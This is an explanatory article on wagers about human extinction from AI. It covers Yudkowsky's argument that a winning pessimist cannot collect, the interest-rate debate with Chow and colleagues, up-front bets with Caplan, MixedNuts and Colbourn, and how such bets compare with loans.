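# Betting on human extinction: Yudkowsky's argument that the winner cannot collect, and bets paid in advance

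## Why can the winner of a bet on human extinction not collect?

A bet on human extinction is a wager between an optimist, who predicts that humanity will survive to a set date, and a pessimist, who predicts that it will not. In an ordinary bet, such as one on an election or a football match, the loser pays the winner once they both know the outcome. A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction cannot be paid, because both people are dead. Most of the recent argument about such bets concerns artificial intelligence, because some people who study its dangers expect it to kill everyone, and sceptics have asked them to bet money on that forecast.

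Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best known of these pessimists. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In TIME in 2023 he wrote that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human to die shortly afterwards. He repeated the prediction in a 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its central sentence, as quoted in The Decoder, is that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The forecast is conditional and has no date, so anyone who wants to bet on it must first choose one.

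People ask forecasters to bet to give them a financial reason not to exaggerate. Someone who announces a 90 percent chance of disaster without betting on it loses no money if the figure is too high. Yudkowsky does not object to betting in general. In a comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), he reported losing two bets of several thousand dollars each the year before, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. After both events, the winners were alive to collect and money still had value.

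### The payoffs of an ordinary bet

Suppose that the two parties stake $100 each on whether humanity will be extinct by 2030.

| | The world survives | The world ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Pessimist** | Loses $100 | Wins $100 on paper, with nobody to pay it and nobody to spend it |
| **Optimist** | Gains $100 | Owes $100 and never pays |

Better odds do not help the pessimist. Let p be the pessimist's probability of extinction, let the optimist stake k dollars against each of the pessimist's dollars, and let u be what a dollar is worth to the winner after the end. The pessimist's expected gain on a $100 stake is then

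−100(1 − p) + 100 × k × p × u

Extinction makes u zero, so k no longer affects the pessimist's expected return. On a $100 stake, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent expects to lose $50, and one who puts it at 99 percent still expects to lose $1. Only a pessimist who is certain of extinction expects to break even. The optimist could offer odds of a million to one and never have to pay. A pessimist's refusal to bet and an optimist's generous odds are therefore not evidence about p.

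Extinction leaves nobody to pay the winner of the bet and no heirs to collect. The winner's death alone would not prevent payment. People buy life insurance, which pays out only after they die, because their heirs can collect from an insurer that is still in business. The winner can't gain in reputation either, because nobody would be left to recognize that the prediction was right, while a pessimist who turns out to be wrong faces years of ridicule.

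In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky listed engineered plagues, physics disasters, nanotechnological warfare and intelligence explosions (runaway improvement in the abilities of AI), and observed that all of them would probably "disrupt settlement of trades (to put it mildly)". It is hard to sell a bet that pays only if the market where it was bought no longer exists. His list included friendly intelligence explosions as well as hostile ones. The problem is therefore not limited to extinction, since a winner would also have nothing worth collecting if everybody lived but money lost its use. To get around this, the post proposed that the optimist pay first, as Caplan did in his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky.

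### Do low interest rates amount to a forecast?

Financial markets might seem to avoid the problem shown in the payoff table, because a trader who expects a catastrophe can profit before it happens, without finding an opponent. The trader buys or sells something whose price will move when other people begin to expect the catastrophe too, and then takes the profit. If such trades are available and nobody is making them, that looks like evidence that well-informed investors do not expect the catastrophe.

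Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument about AI in January 2023, using real interest rates, the yearly return on lending after inflation. They began from a standard relation in macroeconomics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it, and θ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. People have no reason to save for next year if they expect to be dead by then, and little reason if they expect to be very rich, so either expectation leads fewer people to lend and r goes up. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, raising expected growth from 2 percent to the 30 percent that some forecasters associate with advanced AI raises the real rate from 3 percent to 31 percent.

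Actual rates were far lower. The American thirty-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues also calculated what rates should be if investors were merely uncertain. They used the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's yearly probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Her probabilities were 2 percent a year until 2030, rising in steps to 4 percent. They assumed a 15 percent chance that such AI, once built, would exterminate humanity, and 30 percent growth otherwise. The model gave a thirty-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent with no prospect of transformative AI. A 50 percent chance of it arriving by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points.

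Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades off, or the market is badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. The simplest trade is to short long-dated government bonds, which means selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later. This makes money if interest rates rise, because bond prices then fall. Chow and colleagues estimated that about $1 trillion could be made in American government debt alone.

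In the model, raising the chance that the AI is lethal from zero to 100 percent raised the predicted interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. So even if the model is right, we can learn a good deal from an interest rate about whether investors expect an upheaval, but almost nothing about whether they expect to survive it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with an argument about how foresight earns money. A trader who foresees a wheat shortage buys early and profits when the shortage arrives and everyone else starts bidding. The profit depends on other people coming to share the trader's view, which they usually do because something has happened that they can all see. The trader also needs time afterwards to spend the money.

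In his first comment he imagined a bond trader who already knows about "foom", the scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Suppose the next two years bring AI news so alarming that a tenth of the traders in these markets take notice, and a tenth of those hear about foom. Each newcomer reasons that if the forecast is right, everyone dies, and if it is wrong, they will have made an embarrassing trade and lost their job. The newcomers therefore leave their positions unchanged. The first trader can predict this, so they expect no price movement to profit from and do not trade either.

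Near the end of Yudkowsky's story, the best-informed one percent of bond traders take their holidays early and spend their savings with their families, without moving interest rates. After a week, people go back to work laughing nervously, and three weeks later everybody dies. The other traders never admit their mistake and pay the people who saw it coming. Yudkowsky concluded that even someone who learned the date of extinction from an infallible source could not directly profit from it in the market over the next couple of years.

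Benjamin Todd, another commenter in the same thread, roughly estimated how the return on shorting long-dated bonds depends on how quickly interest rates rise. If rates rose by two percentage points over twenty years, the trade would earn about 1.4 percent a year before fees. If the same rise took five years, it would earn 7.4 percent a year. By the same arithmetic, if rates never rose, as in Yudkowsky's story, the trade would lose about 0.6 percent a year until extinction.

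On Yudkowsky's account, people therefore misread the prices. A low interest rate in 2023 is evidence that investors do not expect people generally to become convinced, within the next few years, that everyone is about to die. The rate would be low whether AI turns out to be harmless or kills everyone without a warning that people agree on, so it is not evidence for one outcome over the other.

Yudkowsky allowed that other disasters differ. Astronomers could plot an approaching asteroid, and the public could accept that it was coming while there was still time to trade. In the financial crisis of 2006 to 2008, some traders foresaw the crash and made fortunes, although they could not move enough money to correct the wider market beforehand. In early 2020, a few people bought options that would pay if share prices fell, and made large profits when Covid spread. All of these winners lived to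 see the event and to see others recognize it. But he thought it naive to expect everyone to agree two years in advance that AI would kill them.

Yudkowsky's separate, weaker objection was that nobody can reliably predict how real interest rates will move in a strange situation. If the whole world came to believe in a fixed date of extinction, borrowers would want large loans but lenders might refuse to make them, and he was unsure whether rates would rise or fall. This objection counts against the recommended trade, but also against many others, and the argument about settlement does not depend on it.

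### Saving less and expecting a profit

Yudkowsky thought the post had conflated two ideas. He accepted what he called the Personal Idea, that somebody who knows the world will end in 2030 should not bother saving for retirement. He rejected the Market Idea, that somebody who believes in sudden doom should bet on rising real rates and expect to profit. The two seem alike because both begin with a person who no longer values having money after 2030. That person can act on the Personal Idea without anyone else, by spending their salary as it comes in, but the bet on rates pays only if many other people also change their behaviour soon enough.

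Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has not paid into his 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, for a decade, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). If he is right about extinction, he has had the use of the money without needing a counterparty or a change in bond prices, though he will be poorer in old age if he is wrong.

### Warning time and borrowing

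Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this argument, conceding in their post that the market would never correct itself if a hostile AI wiped out humanity overnight. They added that anyone who relied on this had to believe in a very sudden takeover and also be very sceptical that markets absorb information. Yudkowsky denied that his argument required such scepticism. He said that markets had been slow to react to Covid even though people who bet correctly on it were paid, and that extinction by AI is harder for markets to price because a correct bet on it never pays out.

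The more damaging reply in the thread concerned the first condition. One commenter agreed that Yudkowsky would be right if the economy carried on normally until a sudden end, but doubted that it would. Faster growth might come first, along with AI-assisted terrorism or war, and interest rates would then rise while traders were still around to profit. Joel Becker asked whether it was believable that artists could be storming parliament and accountants out of work while the few traders needed to move a price had still noticed nothing. Yudkowsky's argument requires the time between agreement about the danger and death to be too short to be worth trading on, which is a forecast about investors as much as about AI. The catastrophe need not happen overnight, since he thought that a slower one would also fail to produce agreement in time. His argument does not apply to people who expect AI to bring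 explosive growth without killing everyone. They would be able to collect, so low rates remain evidence against their view.

Chow and colleagues also objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning proves too much, because every trade against a wrong price depends on others eventually correcting it. This objection has some force against the claim that traders are merely inattentive, but less against Yudkowsky, who had argued that extinction is special because the event that would normally force the correction removes the people who would make it. A commenter who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund supported him on different grounds, reporting that these markets seldom price in even known events more than a year or two ahead. If so, thirty-year rates are a poor guide to any distant upheaval, whether or not it is lethal.

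Borrowing is harder for Yudkowsky to dismiss, because a borrower gets the money at once and does not need anyone to agree about anything later. Chow and colleagues pointed out that this holds even if extinction is sudden. One commenter argued that someone who knew for certain that foom, the rapid self-improvement of an AI, would arrive by 2040 could make a guaranteed profit by taking out a loan due that year. Another replied that no lender offers unsecured loans for spending or donations with most of the repayment due fifteen or more years later, because most people who wanted one would default. Asked whether people worried about AI should borrow to pay for safety work, Yudkowsky wrote that they should not do so until the time left is "even blatantly shorter", long-term loans are available, and there is something useful to do with the money.

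## How does an up-front bet work, and which ones has Yudkowsky accepted?

In an up-front bet, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives to a set date. In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Either winner could use the money, because Yudkowsky would have up to thirteen years to spend the $100 before the world ended, and Caplan would be repaid while money still buys things. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn.

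The pessimist's probability now affects whether the bet is worth taking. Let p again be the pessimist's probability of extinction, and ignore interest for the moment. Yudkowsky's expected gain is then

100 − 200(1 − p)

He expects to gain $80 if he puts p at 90 percent, to break even at 50 percent, and to lose $80 at 10 percent. The odds matter too. A pessimist who puts p at only 10 percent could still accept $100 now if he had to repay no more than about $111.

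### The gold scheme of 2007

In his 2007 post "The Apocalypse Bet", Yudkowsky spread the payments over twenty years. He imagined a pessimist who expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and an optimist who expects it to keep its value until 2030. The optimist pays one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and the pessimist then pays two ounces a year until 2030. The pessimist ends up ten ounces ahead if gold becomes worthless in 2020 and ten behind if it keeps its value until 2030. They break even in 2025, so a pessimist whose date is wrong by a year or two still comes out ahead.

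Yudkowsky was designing a market rather than a private wager, and he hoped its prices would yield a date. He chose gold becoming worthless as the test so that the bet would cover every upheaval the post had listed. He saw no way for the bet to separate these causes, so he suggested asking the traders for their reasons. He wrote that if the market's date had hovered around 2080, he would have picked up as much of the "free money" as he dared, so he evidently expected an earlier date. He later added a note to the post conceding that the economist Robin Hanson had shown the scheme would not work because its prices would mostly reflect interest rates.

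Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, described a simpler version in a post for the economics website Econlib (2012). The pessimist takes $1 now and repays a larger sum twelve years later if the predicted ruin has not come. Jones thought $2 should be plenty if the pessimist put up collateral that the optimist could take if not repaid, and suggested perhaps $4 otherwise. The higher repayment would suit an optimist who expected only about half of such pessimists to repay. Jones called the contract an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. A commenter, gwern, pointed out the resemblance to Yudkowsky's scheme and wondered whether the idea was simply economists' folklore.

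### Ten dollars against a thousand

By then Yudkowsky had accepted a bet of this kind. It came out of an argument in the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, his December 2008 post defending, among other things, the idea that an AI might go from below human ability to above it within a week. A commenter with the username Unknown predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's term for designing an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Unknown added that the world would not end and that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses.

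Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything in that situation. If so, he offered to take $10 up front and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the situation came about. Unknown mailed the $10 to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and included a way to prove later who had sent it. Yudkowsky confirmed that the money had arrived and the bet was on. Unknown took the offer as slight evidence that Yudkowsky meant what he said, and admitted moving very slightly towards his position.

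This bet has no end date. Yudkowsky owes the $1,000 only if somebody builds such an AI and the world survives it. He keeps the $10 if the AI ends the world or if nobody ever builds one. Ignoring interest, he comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of having to pay is below 1 percent. Accepting these terms isn't necessarily a confident forecast of doom, because a person who expected no superintelligence for centuries could accept them without fearing AI at all. The price reflects the combined chance that somebody builds a careless superintelligence and that people survive it, and we can't work out either chance separately.

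The terms were also loose. When another commenter asked how long the world had to last after the AI appeared, Unknown proposed a week, because Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI would need no longer than that to take over. Unknown also proposed that the AI should be clearly more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky neither objected to these proposals nor explicitly agreed to them. The two also didn't settle how much care would count as attention to Friendliness. Unknown later argued that ordinary precautions, such as keeping the AI mostly confined, would not count. If they did, the bet might never come due, because the leading AI companies all do some work on safety.

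### A bet for the year 2112

*Bets Registry*, a public list of wagers kept by gwern, Yudkowsky and other members of the online forum LessWrong, places the 2008 bet among those to be "decided eventually". It also lists a second up-front bet, between Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts, as $100 in 2012 against $200 in real terms in 2112. The entry does not specify who paid first, but according to the comments behind it, MixedNuts offered to hand over $100 immediately, Yudkowsky accepted, and MixedNuts sent him the money by PayPal. Yudkowsky may therefore have to repay.

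They were not betting on extinction. Yudkowsky had remarked that the Earth would not last a hundred years, and then explained that by "Earth" he meant the world as we know it. MixedNuts expected that world to continue, and listed what it would contain:

- The Earth would still be the main centre of population, and most people would not have been uploaded, meaning copied into computers.
- Some people would still die of disease, old age or war.
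- Most people would still spend at least a couple of months of their lives doing work they disliked in exchange for scarce resources.
- Most children would still have a biological parent, and would wait at least ten years before making major decisions for themselves.

Yudkowsky would win the bet if an AI killed everyone, but also if a friendly AI abolished ageing and drudgery. MixedNuts described several good outcomes in which the person betting against Yudkowsky would lose, including a world government that nobody disliked.

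The terms heavily favoured Yudkowsky. MixedNuts proposed that Yudkowsky could keep the money if he died, and that if MixedNuts died and then won, the $200 should go to a sensible charity. Repayment would be due once both of them were available, "e.g. thawed", a reference to the hope of one day reviving people frozen at death. Without such a revival or a very long life, Yudkowsky keeps the $100 whatever happens to the world. He told MixedNuts that backing out would be completely understandable, and admitted feeling vaguely guilty once the money arrived.

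### The terms of the bet with Caplan

The registry does not include the 2017 bet. Yudkowsky defined the end of the world much more carefully this time, and Caplan published the terms on his blog in Yudkowsky's wording. The bet concerns nonaligned AI, meaning an advanced AI that humans do not control and that does not pursue what they value. Yudkowsky wins only if such an AI has left no biological humans on the surface of the Earth and is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to things of little humane value. The cosmic endowment is everything in space that people or their descendants could otherwise have used.

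| Situation by 1 January 2030 | Winner under the terms |
|---|---|
| Biological humans still live on the Earth's surface | Caplan |
| A nonaligned AI has removed them and taken most of the cosmic endowment | Yudkowsky |
| Somebody thought it a great idea to build an AI and turn it loose, and it did the same | Yudkowsky |
| A person in control of an AI deliberately used it to end the world in a specific way | Caplan |
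| A war, a disease or an asteroid killed everyone without any AI | Caplan |

Yudkowsky could be right about most of what he fears and still lose the bet. If an AI killed nearly everyone but left a few people alive on the surface, Caplan would win without needing a judge. But if something other than AI ended the world, Caplan's win would be worthless to him. He remarked that he would have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect after any of them. The cause matters in practice only if somebody survives to claim the money, for example underground or away from the Earth.

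Yudkowsky's terms also cover disputes about the outcome. If everyone still seems to be walking around and nobody definitely knows of any event involving such an AI, Caplan wins. Yudkowsky cannot object that the world might be a simulation or that an AI might be deceiving them both. In other ambiguous cases, a third party acceptable to both will decide, giving most weight to the fate of the cosmic endowment, because that is what Yudkowsky says he cares about. If the US government abandons or distorts the consumer price index, which they use to adjust the $200 for inflation, they will agree on a substitute or ask a third party for one.

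If Caplan dies before 2030, his heirs can collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200. In the bet with MixedNuts, by contrast, Yudkowsky's death would cancel the debt just as the end of the world would. Because the bet with Caplan covers both sides' heirs, a pessimist who merely expects to die young has no special reason to accept it.

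Caplan described the bet more loosely in April 2022 in an interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said Yudkowsky had insisted that the bet refer to the surface of the Earth, so that he would still win if a few people survived in mine shafts, while Caplan had been willing to bet on complete extinction. Caplan did not mention the cosmic endowment. He could not remember the exact odds and thought they might be two to one. Caplan stands to receive two dollars for each one he paid, but one of those is his own money returned, so a bookmaker would call the odds even. He also told the host, Rob Wiblin, that Yudkowsky was "quite confident" that hostile AI would arrive by January 2030. Yudkowsky had given a different account five years earlier, in a comment under Caplan's announcement.

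### Why did Yudkowsky want the bet?

According to that comment, the bet began as a joke about the two men's records. Yudkowsky had lost his 2016 bets on AlphaGo and Trump even though he had sided both times with the "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments. He had lost smaller bets before, including a $25 bet in the LessWrong registry that a standard physics reference work would contain no conclusive evidence of the Higgs boson by 2014.

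In April 2016, Caplan counted nine wins and no losses, with thirteen bets still open (Caplan, 2016). He reported three more wins just after the presidential election in November (Caplan, 2016). One of these particularly impressed Yudkowsky. Caplan had bet that Trump would not concede by Saturday, and he won because Trump won the election and had nothing to concede.

Yudkowsky asked to bet Caplan that the world would end, on the idea that if Caplan always wins and Yudkowsky always loses, the bet would save the world. He required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities". One commenter, Kevin Dick, took this half seriously, guessing that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that the bet would affect the outcome and regarded it as cheap insurance. Yudkowsky described the idea as humorous.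 Much of Caplan's record, which had reached 23 wins out of 23 by the time of the podcast, has a more ordinary explanation. He said there that he tries harder to get a bet when somebody says something he finds ridiculous, though he would still have expected to win only about 18.

The bet is therefore poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed about 2030. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of extinction by then is 50 percent, but he could have chosen the bet while believing the chance was lower, because he hoped to lose it, much as people buy good-luck charms without believing that they work. He emphasized that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. The stake is also too small to be strong evidence. At worst he loses $100 in real terms over thirteen years, far less than he lost on either of his 2016 bets.

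Yudkowsky allowed that people might draw some conclusion from the 2030 date. When he imagined what he could get out of Caplan's winning streak, his intuition was that the most he could reasonably ask was for the world to last until 2030. This suggests he already thought survival far beyond 2030 was a lot to hope for, but it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was before then.

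## Is an up-front bet anything more than a loan?

When Yudkowsky proposed his gold scheme in 2007, Robin Hanson replied in the comments that all such bets "will just recover interest rates". Handing over gold now in return for more gold later is lending, so the terms of the bet amount to an interest rate. Hanson pointed out that interest rates depend on how much people prefer to have things sooner and on whether they believe anyone will have to repay. A trader might accept a high rate because he expects the end of the world or because he is impatient, and Hanson thought it very hard to separate the two reasons.

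Yudkowsky at first defended the scheme as ethically different from a bank loan. He would have been uncomfortable borrowing from a bank on the expectation that he would never have to repay, but in an explicit bet both parties would know why the borrower wanted the money. He also thought it would be interesting to see whether traders who were thinking about superintelligence would arrive at a different interest rate from everyone else. Hanson answered that nobody could make traders think about a particular topic, since they would think about whatever seemed most relevant to the price.

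Yudkowsky eventually conceded the point in his note on the post. In 2012 he went further in the comments on *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post about Garett Jones's version of the idea. He asked whether Jones had an answer to Hanson's objection, which he called "a bit knockdown", and wrote that he should have just said "Oops" in 2007.

Five years later Yudkowsky made the bet with Caplan anyway, and the economist Scott Sumner raised the objection again in a comment on Caplan's announcement. Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He allowed that the bet might be worthwhile as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put their predictions on record, but thought it was otherwise just a loan.

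Caplan partly conceded this when he announced the bet. Money that earns 5.5 percent a year in real terms doubles in thirteen years, so if he could get that rate elsewhere, he would have his $200 by 2030 without betting. He therefore called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He considered rates that high very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's end-of-the-world scenario.

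### Comparing the bet with a loan

Suppose the pessimist receives X dollars now and repays R times as much, in real terms, after T years if the world survives. Let p again be his probability of extinction, and let d be the yearly rate at which he discounts future money, so that at 3 percent he is indifferent between $100 today and $103 a year from now. To him, the bet is worth

X − (1 − p) × RX / (1 + d)^T

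This is positive, and he does better by betting than by doing nothing, when

p > 1 − (1 + d)^T / R

In the Caplan bet, R is 2 and T is about 13. Without discounting, the threshold is the same 50 percent as before, but for a pessimist who discounts at 3 percent a year it is about 27 percent. At 5.5 percent it falls to roughly zero, so someone who thought extinction impossible would still break even.

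These numbers illustrate Hanson's difficulty. A person who never discounts but sees a 5.2 percent risk of extinction every year will value the bet the same as a person who sees no risk and discounts at 5.5 percent, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them accept it. The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* similarly argues that accepting the money in Yudkowsky's bet is weak evidence of what people believe, because some discount the future heavily or are bad at saving.

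Now suppose that the pessimist can also borrow X from a bank at a real rate b, with everything due at the end. Extinction would cancel the bank debt just as it would cancel the bet, so he multiplies both repayments by the same chance of survival. The bet is cheaper when

(1 − p) × RX < (1 − p) × X(1 + b)^T

which simplifies to

R < (1 + b)^T

The probability of extinction doesn't affect the choice between the bet and a bank loan, so a pessimist who puts it at 90 percent and an optimist who puts it at 1 percent should both prefer whichever has the lower interest rate. On Caplan's terms, they should take the bet if a bank would charge more than 5.5 percent after inflation, and otherwise borrow from the bank. The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* works through a similar case, in which a bet of $100 now against $200 in ten years is equivalent to a loan at 7.18 percent with all the interest deferred.

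Few real loans are that convenient for a pessimist, because most borrowers have to start repaying immediately. A $100 loan at 5.5 percent, repaid in thirteen equal yearly instalments, requires payments of about $11 a year. If the world ended after ten years, the borrower would already have repaid about $110, whereas with an up-front bet he would have repaid nothing.

Some lenders offer balloon loans, where the borrower repays most or all of the money at the end. *Loans are bets on doom* explains that these are risky for the lender, who may get nothing if the borrower defaults late in the term. Most are therefore mortgages on land, and fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis. A pessimist who lacks land or a steady income may not be able to get one. He then has to compare the bet with doing nothing, so p matters again.

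### Spending the money and still repaying it

The calculations so far assume that a pessimist who turns out to be wrong will repay. But he is supposed to benefit by spending the money before the world ends, so he may not have it when the debt falls due.

If he receives $100 and sets aside the full $200 to guarantee repayment, he has $100 less to spend before the end than if he had refused the bet. He could invest a smaller sum instead, but at a real return of 5 percent he would still need about $106 today to have $200 in thirteen years. He has money left over only if he can safely earn more than the bet's implied interest rate, and then he would profit even if he didn't expect extinction.

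If the pessimist spends the money instead, the optimist bears the credit risk, meaning the chance that the world survives but the pessimist does not repay. One critic on LessWrong concluded that the Caplan scheme gives neither side a coherent incentive, because the optimist has no reason to expect the pessimist to save the money, and a pessimist who does save it has tied up double the sum until the end of the world. Another objected that Caplan's $100 would make no difference to what Yudkowsky could spend until he had used up all his other savings.

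In 2012, one commenter on *Betting on bad futures* argued that a believer in the coming end would have spent everything by the predicted date, so an optimist who knew this would never lend to them. Another thought that expecting the world to end next year was itself evidence that a person could not be trusted with a loan. Under Caplan's announcement, a commenter called Sam suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to how strongly he held his forecast. Ted Sanders thought the value of the bet depended above all on whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle in 2030.

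Caplan had little margin for non-payment. If he could have earned a real 5 percent on shares, his $100 would have grown to about $189 by 2030, so the bet was worthwhile only if he expected to get back at least 94 percent of the promised $200. Optimists can ask for a larger repayment to cover the risk of non-payment. Jones's two suggested repayments, $2 with collateral and $4 without, correspond to yearly rates of about 6 and 12 percent. The whole difference is a charge for credit risk, which makes it even harder to infer anyone's forecast from the price.

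The pessimist can ease this dilemma by working to earn the repayment if the date passes and he is still alive, instead of repaying from the money he was given. The 2012 commenters referred to the skills and knowledge he could use to do this as his human capital, although one noted that he might go bankrupt instead. Another suggestion on LessWrong was to make repayment due a year after the bet is decided, so that a pessimist who had spent everything would have time to earn it back.

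The pessimist may also have assets that he would keep anyway. When someone objected in 2012 that a pessimist would rather sell his collateral and spend the proceeds than pledge it, another commenter replied that he could pledge a house and go on living in it. Savings can serve the same purpose. A pessimist who puts extinction at 60 percent still sees a 40 percent chance that he will need money afterwards, so he has good reason to save some. If he repays out of those savings, he has had more to spend before the date and has less after it, as he agreed. The objection is strongest when the pessimist is almost certain of extinction, or when the repayment is large compared with what he owns and can earn, which is hardly true of Caplan's $200.

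### Greg Colbourn's bets

Larger bets test this better. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who had lost confidence in work on extinction risk and come to prefer animal welfare, proposed one to Greg Colbourn. Colbourn had told him that human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90 percent likely to end in doom. Under the terms in Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo planned to direct the money to The Humane League, an animal charity.

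Colbourn had wanted to bet with Caplan as well, and in 2026 he did. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

| Up-front bet | Paid at the start | Repayment in real terms | Time to repay | Implied interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts and Yudkowsky, 2012 | $100 | $200 | 100 years | 0.7% a year |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | About 13 years | 5.5% a year |
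| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | About 3.7 years | 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% a year |

All four bets repay double, but Colbourn's are far more expensive. A pessimist who discounts at 3 percent a year and would have taken Caplan's 2017 terms at a 27 percent chance of extinction would need about 44 percent to accept either of Colbourn's. Caplan was pleased to be doubling his money in less than four years. He argued that pessimists should like the new bet better too, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected and his defeat should look more foreseeable than it did in 2017. That is a reason to prefer the bet to doing nothing, but not to a loan. Whatever the news about AI, a four-year loan of $250 at a real rate of 10 percent would leave Colbourn owing about $366 instead of $500.

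In the comments on the 2024 bet, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the market for a bet like this was simply the market for four-year personal loans. Colbourn, he said, could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about €15,000 four years later, which works out at roughly 11 percent a year. He said that Colbourn could also donate €10,000 of his own, and that if he couldn't afford to, Grilo should worry about being repaid.

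Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but he feared that the rate might rise above 15 percent and that he might lose the collateral. Stein-Perlman was right if only interest is considered, because even at 15 percent throughout, a €10,000 loan would have grown to only about €16,700 by January 2028, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation. Grilo replied to a similar argument that a person who finds a bet worthwhile should borrow from banks until further loans are no cheaper than the bet, and then take both. That is sound advice for someone who can keep borrowing, but it doesn't make the bet a good substitute for a cheaper loan.

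Colbourn said that his main motive was to show how serious he was about the danger, rather than to borrow cheaply. He would consider the bet a success if the attention it drew persuaded even one more person to share his alarm. He had hoped that his opponent would be someone who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. Another commenter objected that when people bet at a loss for publicity, it becomes harder to learn from bets what anybody believes.

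Colbourn denied that he expected a loss. He put the chance of never having to repay at about 50 percent, and hoped that his investments would more than double if the world survived. Those investment gains help him only if he would otherwise have sold investments to make the donation himself. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount given in 2028, when it might be too late. By that measure he would gain even if he were certain to repay, so his acceptance of the bet is clearer evidence of his sense of urgency than of his probability of extinction.

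Commenters in the same discussion also discussed the lock-up problem, referring to an earlier exchange between Colbourn and Yudkowsky. One agreed with Yudkowsky that Colbourn had no obvious financial gain if he firmly locked up the money he would have to repay. Another argued that Colbourn would do better to donate a sum himself than to lock up twice as much, and never see it again, so that someone else would donate that sum. Colbourn replied that he would get any excess collateral back, and that he intended to hold about half his money for the long term anyway because he gave humanity about an even chance of surviving the next five years. He added that Yudkowsky had not answered his last question.

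Strangers were less willing than Grilo to trust Colbourn. He had been offering on X to repay double after five years, on bets of up to $250,000, and by spring 2024 he had found one taker, for about $30. He said that at worst he could repay by selling a house he rented out. But somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract pledging the house probably could not be enforced. He could deposit money with a third party, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and he would be unable to use the money for years. An automated contract in cryptocurrency would need far more collateral than the debt, in case prices crashed. One commenter warned that if Colbourn pledged the house, the law might treat the arrangement as a mortgage with an interest rate high enough to count as usury.

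Grilo went ahead without collateral. His €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028 in a global share fund earning 5 percent a year after inflation. He therefore needed to receive, on average, at least 60 percent of the €20,000 to come out ahead, and he expected about 90 percent. The risk of extinction barely affected the calculation, since he put it at one in ten million a year. He relied on what he knew of Colbourn and on information Colbourn had shared, and he was reassured by Colbourn's charitable reasons for betting.

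Those reasons could also tempt Colbourn not to pay. If he still believes in early 2028 that everyone is about to die, he may think €20,000 would do more good in a campaign against AI than at an animal charity. Grilo considered this possibility, but he expected the danger to look much the same in 2028 as in 2024 and concluded that Colbourn would keep his word.

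## Does declining to bet or borrow show that a pessimist does not believe the forecast?

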